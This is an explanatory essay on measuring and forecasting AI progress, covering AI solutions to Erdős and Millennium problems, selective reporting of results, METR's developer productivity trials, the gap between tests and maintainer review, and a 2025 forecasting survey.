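The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems that he couldn't solve. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that 685 of the 1,105 problems were listed as open at the end of October 2025. They explain that "open" roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

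Sawhney was using ChatGPT to search the literature when it found a published solution to one of the Erdős problems. Scientific American reports that he then contacted Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, and together they found old solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, since the model had found existing papers that Bloom hadn't known about, and Weil deleted the post.

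All ten solutions were real, but human mathematicians had found them first. Anyone who believed the post would have recorded an AI milestone too early. A clearer case came in January 2026, when Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem #281 in number theory. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, with a proof rather different from earlier ones.

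The website's totals are also a poor measure of what AI has discovered. Scientific American reports that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October, mostly by finding existing papers. But the list still had 652 open problems when Bloom drew on it for a new benchmark in 2026, only 33 fewer than the previous October, because he keeps adding problems. Someone could cite the first figure to argue that AI was clearing the list, or the second to argue that it had made little difference.

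### Problems that mathematicians had tried hard to solve

Bloom used to criticize people who treated his list as a benchmark for AI. Many of the problems that AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular, and the solutions were often simple variations on well-known techniques. Tao gives similar warnings on a wiki that tracks AI's contributions to the list. The problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, and nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones.

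That objection no longer applies to all of the successes. In spring 2026 Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an open problem, and the model solved it. Physics World reports that mathematicians had worked on the problem for 60 years without success. On May 20 OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. The AI showed that it can grow faster than he thought.

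Bloom, writing with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, calls the solutions of this problem, #146 and #183 a watershed for AI in mathematical research (Adamczewski and Bloom 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). All three problems were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers. Bloom's opinion carries some weight because he had been skeptical of earlier claims about his own list.

AI has since settled problem #1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The powers of two have this property, so a set of *n* such numbers can fit between 1 and 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that nobody could improve on this by more than some constant factor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for large enough *n*, the numbers can fit below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however small. The best previous construction needed numbers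 up to about 22% of 2ⁿ.

### Counting the failures

Adamczewski and Bloom quote a lecture that Tao gave in 2026: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the failures, we can't tell a better model from a busier crowd, since

number of solutions = number of attempts × success rate

At a 1% success rate, 1,000 attempts should produce about ten solutions, and 10,000 attempts should produce about 100, even if the model hasn't changed. Attempts on the Erdős problems became much more common after October 2025, so a growing list of solutions doesn't by itself show how quickly AI is improving. Attention is also uneven across problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) examines 50 records of AI work on open problems, at least 14 of which concern Erdős problems.

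*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that Tao's wiki doesn't record how many problems people attempted, and that it mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. To fill this gap, the mathematicians Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven started a database that also records failures. It showed a success rate of 1% to 2% in early 2026. Tao noted that with more than 600 open problems, even this rate gives a respectable number of solutions, though mostly to the easier problems.

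Other groups have chosen a set of problems and reported the results for the whole set. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on 353 statements of Erdős problems written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Another group used AI to screen 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open and then had experts examine the results. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose for their difficulty and interest. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems from across mathematics.

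| Who or what tried the problems | Number tried | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| The AI screening of Bloom's list | 700 | 13 | 1.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, on Bloom's 68 conjectures | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's internal model | about 4,000 | about 234 | about 6% |

These percentages measure different things. The nine statements in the top row came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of those problems unambiguously resolved. The 13 successes in the screening include solutions that the AI found in old papers, and some of the 700 problems may not have been open. *From Solvers to Research* therefore warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs.

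OpenAI published its results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on October 6, 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release covered 372 problems, with full solutions to 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The table counts only the full solutions. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, so the rate evidently depends a great deal on which problems the model gets.

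But the 372 results included apparent proofs for 90 entries, or 18%, on a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. By comparison, the model had some success on about 9% of all 4,000 problems. An AI compiled the ranking, which may not match what mathematicians consider important, but the figures suggest that the model did at least as well on prominent problems as on the rest.

A low success rate also looks less bad when compared with the human record. Mathematicians don't publish their failed attempts either, and human experts had solved none of the 68 conjectures on Bloom's list, though they had worked on many of them for decades. The full counts correct the impression that a model can solve most open problems it is given.

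### What 68 hard problems show

Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models worked without human help or internet access and had to produce a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its opposite. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures that four slightly older models had failed to resolve. This is unlikely to be luck, because it resolved one in all six of its attempts and the other in all four. The comparison is much better evidence of progress than a growing list of announcements, because all five models had the same problems and the same budget.

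The extra attempts also show how selective reporting changes the result. With larger budgets and repeated tries, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more conjectures, including problem #1. An announcement that it had solved five of Bloom's hardest problems would be true, but it would omit 172 failed attempts on 56 other conjectures and a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. The benchmark run suggests a cost of only about $10,000 per solution, because both of its successes were on conjectures that the model could solve every time.

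Selection also lowers AI's score on this benchmark. Bloom chose from problems still open in August 2026, after AI had solved some of the famous ones. If we add back the three problems whose solutions he called a watershed, AI has solved five of 71, or 7%, instead of two of 68. This figure mixes different models and budgets, so it is only a rough guide. The models may also have found correct arguments but received no credit because they couldn't translate them into Lean.

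Some counts of all attempts include small improvements as well as solutions. In 2025, mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better constructions, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36, and fell short in the rest. AlphaEvolve therefore matched or beat the previous best on 88% of the problems, but improved on it in only 34%. One of the mathematicians said an expert in the area might have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work.

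### The best of many tries

Failed attempts don't make a successful proof less correct. GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, about which trees a network must contain, in only one of three attempts, but the conjecture is now a theorem. The two failures are evidence about the model's cost and reliability, and don't affect whether it reached the milestone.

Test scores are different because every score includes some luck. Suppose a company enters 27 versions of a model in a leaderboard, and all 27 are equally good. Some will score above their true level and some below, and the company publishes only the highest score. The standard error is the typical size of the luck in a single score. If the luck follows the usual bell curve, then on average

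highest of 27 scores = true level + 2.0 × standard error

The gain grows slowly with more entries, from about 0.6 standard errors for the better of two to about 1.5 for the best of ten and 2.5 for the best of 100. Like the jump from screening, it happens only once unless companies keep entering more versions.

The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. The researchers also entered two identical copies of another model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. If a 17-point gap is typical of identical entries, each score has a standard error of about 15 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 30 points above its true level by luck.

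One pair of scores is weak evidence for that estimate. Meta's variants surely differed in quality, so part of the best one's lead would have been real. A company can also get an unbiased score for its best variant by testing it again after choosing it, since luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to the new ones.

A company can also report a high score that nobody else can reproduce because the company tested a different system from the one it released. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very difficult mathematics, when no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April, and it scored about 10%.

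Luck can't account for most of this gap. OpenAI's score was probably based on 180 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so the best of 27 equally good entries would gain only about 6.5 points by chance. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of questions. OpenAI had also changed the model before releasing it. Both scores may have been accurate for the systems tested, but the public could use only the lower-scoring one.

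Epoch AI measured a score of about 25% for GPT-5 in August 2025, which puts the milestone about eight months later than OpenAI's announcement did. A forecaster who predicted 25% for mid-2025 was about half a year too slow by OpenAI's measurement and almost exactly right by Epoch AI's. An error of that size matters a lot for forecasts about the next year but very little for forecasts about the 2030s.

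### A milestone named in advance

The best reply to the argument from publicity is that companies can't choose which milestones forecasters named years ago, even though they can choose which successes to announce. If people agree on a problem beforehand, unreported failures on other problems don't affect when someone solves it.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. That year, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts from industry, universities and government how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

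A quarter of the experts on the panel put the chance of the event by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. Superforecasters and the public gave answers similar to the experts'. A straight line between the median answers for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in about 2037.

OpenAI's agents resolved one of the problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids move, on September 5, 2026. Mathematicians wanted to know whether solutions always stay well-behaved, and the AI found one that develops a singularity. In such a singularity, according to Quanta Magazine, part of the fluid begins to flow infinitely quickly.

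On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a letter that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right situation, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude's contribution clearly meets the LEAP question's standard of substantial assistance.

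The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that it was correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, two programs had confirmed that it proved exactly the library's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. These checks prevent the mistake of October 2025, when people took an announcement as evidence of a discovery that AI hadn't made.

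### How surprising was it?

The LEAP question had fixed dates, so it avoids the problem that made Olympiad gold look early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) put the 60% forecast in its abstract a year before the Riemann proof, so its authors evidently thought it one of their most important results, and it was not picked out only after the proofs.

The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, which implies roughly 5% by November 2026 if we spread it evenly over the period. LEAP asked many other questions, so this one result is only moderate evidence that the experts were too cautious. Solutions to two Millennium problems in less than three months are somewhat stronger evidence, though they aren't independent.

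Other forecasts also predicted too late a date. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 and about a 26% chance of a solution before 2030. That question is stricter than LEAP's, because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. The Riemann proof probably doesn't qualify because Alpöge guided the AI, so Metaculus and LEAP could reasonably record different dates for what most people would call the same milestone.

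Metaculus also had a forecast for the Riemann hypothesis itself, which was in the 2040s as recently as July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz thinks comparing the proof with these dates is slightly unfair, because many forecasters enter a number and don't update it. People who were paying attention in November probably expected the proof sooner than 2035, though he doubts they expected anything like 2026. Outdated forecasts make progress look more surprising than it was to the people who made them.

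Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence against selection than earlier results were, because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. When AI solved other famous problems, one could reasonably ask whether those had turned out to be the easy ones for AI.

With six Millennium problems open, the first solution to any of them will usually come well before the expected date for a particular one, just as the best of 27 scores is usually better than the average. The LEAP experts could allow for this because their question was about any of the problems. The Metaculus forecast covered only the Riemann hypothesis, so the chance to pick the easiest of several problems can't explain why it was late.

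### How publicity can change the date

The reply is right that unannounced failures can't bring a named milestone forward, but publicity can delay the announcement, which makes AI progress look slower than it is. Alpöge finished the general version of the proof on November 16, four days before releasing it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the timing was subject to a constraint that Alpöge had discussed with Anthropic's leaders.

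A problem's fame can also lead to an earlier solution by attracting effort. According to a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI heard rumors that somebody had resolved two of the Millennium problems, then set its agents to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. The agents resolved Navier–Stokes in about 88 hours. They produced about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) across all the problems, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes, so more than half of the output went to problems other than the one in the headline.

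Few problems will ever get that much effort. By contrast, the 2016 survey of AI researchers included Angry Birds, which no major laboratory seems to have cared about and which AI still hasn't mastered. Forecasters tend to name the milestones that companies most want to reach, so these probably arrive sooner than equally difficult but obscure tasks. Forecasters should allow for this. Those who expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035 may have underestimated both how hard companies would try and how good their models would be.

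Publicity can therefore explain why AI seems to solve most of the problems people give it, and it can shift the date of a test score by several months. It can't explain why a proof forecast for 2035 appeared in 2026. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics, but we can infer less from this about the many tasks that are neither famous nor as easy to check as a proof.

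After underestimating AI progress, forecasters may now be overestimating it. In about a week after the Riemann proof, the chance on prediction markets that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. The same markets put the chance of a verified solution before the end of 2026 at 16%, which Mowshowitz thought was too high.

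## The trial that timed programmers with and without AI

In early 2025, the evaluation group METR timed programmers doing real work with and without AI. A computer can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but finding out whether AI helps programmers finish sooner requires a trial like this one. Developers, economists and machine learning experts all expected AI to save a lot of time, but the programmers took longer with it. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the result is out of date as a description of them. It is still useful as a record of forecasts, because it is one of the few cases in which people made numerical predictions about something a program can't score.

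### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for it.

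AI was allowed on 136 tasks and forbidden on 110. Where it was allowed, developers could use any tools they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

| Estimate | Change in time |
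|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The experts predicted that a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 62 minutes with it, and the developers predicted 76, but it took 119, a 19% slowdown. Simple averages gave a larger slowdown of 34%, but random assignment had by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the 19% figure adjusts for this.

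The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time with AI. The trial is only modest evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but strong evidence that it didn't save them the 24% of their time that they had forecast. Their forecast was more than five standard errors from the result on the logarithmic scale that the researchers used. Because only 16 developers took part, allowing for chance in who they were widens the interval somewhat, but not nearly enough to include the forecasts.

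The developers had some idea of where AI would help. It didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the less time they expected it to save, the more it slowed them. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had the opposite problem, since they forecast the total well but had only a weak sense of the order.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complicated. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, and its output was unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

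The experts knew about the trial's design and the projects in it, so they had a fair chance to allow for most of this. They may have relied too much on earlier experiments, which had found time savings of 21% and 56% on artificial tasks. In the one that found 56%, developers wrote a very basic web server that had to pass automated tests. If such results shaped the forecasts, forecasters were generalizing from tasks that automated tests could grade to work that needed another person's approval.

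This is strong evidence of one mistake. All 88 experts answered the same question, so the trial adds only one resolved question to the record, however many of them got it wrong. The question would have been resolved whichever way the result went, which avoids the problem that made Olympiad gold look early. But the trial would probably have attracted less attention if it had confirmed the forecasts.

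### What the follow-up couldn't measure

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Across more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. It estimated a 4% reduction for the new developers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Both intervals include zero, but the one for returning developers extends to the 38% time saving that machine learning experts had forecast for the first trial. Those experts may have been right about how much time AI would eventually save, but a year or so early.

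METR considers the new data unreliable because the people and tasks that would have shown the largest time savings were often missing. More developers refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

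A few missing tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI but 20 without it. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer holds back the tenth task, the measured saving will be zero.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to adjust for selection among both tasks and developers. It estimated a speedup of about 20%, though its author deliberately chose assumptions that tend to raise the estimate.

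The first trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant reports holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones, so the measured slowdown may have been too large. But the developers would have had to hold back many such tasks, or a few on which AI saved an enormous amount of time, for this to explain the whole miss.

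This selection effect makes AI look less useful than it is, whereas publicity makes it look more capable. The effect also gets worse as AI improves, because people become less willing to work without it.

Asking people how much AI helps them avoids the problem of missing tasks, but the results again depend on their optimistic estimates. In early 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answers were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. They estimated that in March 2025 it had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. Many of the first trial's tasks date from February and March 2025, when AI was slowing its developers down. The two studies covered different people doing different work, and value isn't the same as speed, so both results could be right. But the trial's developers misjudged AI's effect by 39 percentage points even though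 they had just finished their tasks. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for the survey replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the developers' mistake, reported the smallest gains.

By early 2026, AI was probably saving experienced developers time, and anyone who cites the 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI is mistaken. How much time it saved was much less certain, because METR had no reliable measurement and was redesigning its experiments to get one.

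### Why easily checked tasks improve faster

When a program can check a task, developers get a clear training signal, and the check remains useful after training. Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) that a model can write its own tests, run them, and keep fixing its work until it passes. A bad decision then wastes some time but rarely ruins the project. Anyone can also easily turn such a task into a benchmark, so companies have a score to aim for and the public soon hears when it rises.

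Greenblatt sorts tasks into three groups: those a model can check for itself while working, those a company can mark during training but the model can't easily check while working, and those that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks models do far better on the first group than on the second, and that the difference between the second and third is much smaller. If he is right, the chance to retry helps models more than being trained on tasks that can be marked.

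As of March 2026, Greenblatt tentatively estimated that models could succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, as long as the tasks needed few new ideas. That time horizon was about 20 times as long as the one on METR's own tasks. He thought the horizon on ordinary internal work at AI companies was a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. By these estimates, the horizon on the most favorable software tasks was 40 to 60 times as long as on everyday work at AI companies.

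Naam's ratios of benchmark to internal horizons are far larger than Greenblatt's two or three, partly because Naam uses 80% success instead of 50% and estimates the benchmark horizons from other test scores. The gap may also have grown since March, when Greenblatt saw no rapid growth. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted.

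AI can make little progress even on a task that is easy to check. In Greenblatt's tests, an AI system did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on large software projects, although the code was low quality. On an AI research problem that was also easy to check, it made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mainly because it was bad at finding good ideas and choosing among them.

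Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it looked for an acceleration in AI capabilities. The three measures on which progress had sped up mostly concerned programming and mathematics. Progress on another test, WeirdML V2, hadn't, perhaps because companies had not focused their training on that kind of setup. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed a change.

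### Code that passes its tests

Even within programming, passing an automatic check can be much easier than producing work that people want. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model succeeds on a problem if its code passes a set of tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 pieces of code that AI had written to solve problems from three of these projects. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written the code.

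Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also had them review human-written solutions that their projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR counted 68% as a perfect score. A model whose code the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or broke the project's conventions, but some damaged other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem.

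METR doesn't think this shows a basic limit on the models' abilities. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise code after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model compared was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers' verdicts also seemed to be improving more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

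Because of this gap, the date when AI gains an ability can depend on how the forecasting question measures it. A question about test scores would have resolved well before one that required maintainers to accept the same percentage of the code, though both could reasonably have had the title "When will AI fix most software bugs?"

### How the tilt enters forecasting questions

A forecasting question needs a clear answer, preferably one that people can look up for free. Answering METR's question about developers took about 490 hours of work, which at $150 an hour comes to roughly $74,000 in developer pay alone. A benchmark also costs money to build, but after that, scoring a new model is fairly cheap, and companies often publish the scores themselves.

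This tilts the questions towards verifiable tasks in two ways. Question writers choose abilities that are easy to check, and when they ask about something harder to check, they often substitute an easier measure, such as a benchmark score in place of usefulness to programmers. Some things that are easy to check, such as AI companies' revenue, aren't tasks that a model can practice, but AI abilities that are easy to check usually are.

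Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Eight concern verifiable tasks, and each of these really has a 75% chance. The other two concern tasks that are hard to check, and each has a 25% chance. The expected number of arrivals is

8(0.75) + 2(0.25) = 6.5

so the forecaster, who expected five, will tend to look too cautious. With five questions of each kind, the expected number would be exactly five and the forecasts would look unbiased. With two verifiable tasks and eight that are hard to check, it would be 3.5, and the same forecaster would look too optimistic.

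A reviewer could try to correct for this by weighting the two kinds of task equally. Each hard-to-check question would then count four times as much as a verifiable one and move the overall score by 25 percentage points. Two questions also can't show much about the tasks they represent. Assuming the milestones are independent, both will fail to arrive 56% of the time if each has a 25% chance, but also 25% of the time if the forecaster's 50% is correct.

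The tilt toward easily checked tasks makes the misses on the other eight weaker evidence about other kinds of work. They are still forecasting errors, because a forecaster who knows that a task is easy to check should expect faster progress on it. Greenblatt did, but he still underestimated the progress. He expected the time horizon on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and it was 20 times as long.

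### If verifiable work matters most

Verifiable tasks include much of software and mathematics, and they may matter more than their share of the economy suggests. If AI that is good at programming speeds up AI research, abilities that are hard to check could arrive sooner too. To predict when they will arrive, a list in which eight of ten tasks are verifiable might be more useful than one that represents all human work.

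Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, for several reasons, including how well models did on easily checked software tasks. Some AI research is also easy to check, such as writing a faster version of an experiment from an exact description, or building internal tools. But most of it requires either expensive experiments or good judgment about what to try and what the results mean. He expects that excellent performance on the easily checked part alone would speed up research moderately before something else held the companies back. The speedup could still be large because, as he understands it, much current progress comes from fairly routine research that very fast engineers with mediocre judgment could do.

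The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

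The assessment supports the view that AI is speeding up AI research. But much of that evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it can't show whether the models are also improving twice as fast at work that requires judgment. If they aren't, the doubling is partly another result of the tilt toward tasks with clear answers.

METR has begun to test such work directly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This is progress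 on a hard-to-check task, but Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, which leaves forecasters with little to extrapolate from.

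## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 made by people who expected fast progress

Experts expected AI to save programmers far more time in early 2025 than it did, but they had few earlier results to go on. Benchmark scores are easier to extrapolate, and people who thought human-level AI was only a few years away forecast scores on several benchmarks for 2025. Their forecasts were about right on average, though the best-known scenario of very fast progress predicted more than occurred. In 2026, some of the same people concluded that they had expected too little progress. Habitual caution can't explain this, because few forecasters had expected more progress than they did.

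### A survey for 2025

In late 2024 the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts 421 respondents, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of that group had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

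Five questions were about the benchmarks RE-Bench, Cybench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld tests simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

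| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at December's rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
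| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Results were above the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, so someone could cite the survey as another case of AI beating expectations, but the forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, results averaged about 6.5 points above the forecasts, compared with 11.6 points in the first year of Steinhardt's contest. An average of 81% of respondents' ranges contained the result across the five benchmarks, so the ranges were about the right width. That average is based on only five results and on the minority of respondents who gave valid ranges.

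Some of the results are less certain than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and called the forecast fairly close, then raised the figure to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. OSWorld's tasks also changed during the year, so people were partly forecasting scores on a version of the test that didn't exist yet.

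Several respondents tried to allow for how companies choose what to publish. On Cybench, many thought companies would hold back high scores, because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. A high score appeared anyway, and the forecast was 20 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected companies to train hard for a benchmark they advertise. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but the forecast was still seven points too high. Together, all the models Epoch AI had run on this test had solved only 87% of the problems, so the median forecast of 88% required one model to do better than all of them combined.

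The median forecast on FrontierMath was off by less than a point, but this was partly a coincidence. OpenAI announced its score for o3 while the survey was open. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. According to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, 138 people answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The two groups' errors largely cancelled out when their answers were pooled. The later group also started from OpenAI's own measurement, which was higher than any score Epoch AI got from o3, and this may have pushed their forecasts up.

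Four other questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, while the forecasts implied between one and two increases on average. If the questions were independent, calibrated forecasters would see this result about 12% of the time, so it is only slight evidence that the forecasts were too low. The fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. The forecast for it was 40%, and the result could have made the record look better or worse.

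### Money and public opinion

The largest error was about revenue, which came to nearly twice the forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly two-fifths of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents were extending a trend of two- or threefold growth.

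Respondents also expected public concern about AI to more than quadruple, but it rose by less than 50%. This fits the frequent complaint that AI enthusiasts predict benchmarks correctly but overestimate how much the technology matters to other people. However, respondents did not overestimate revenue.

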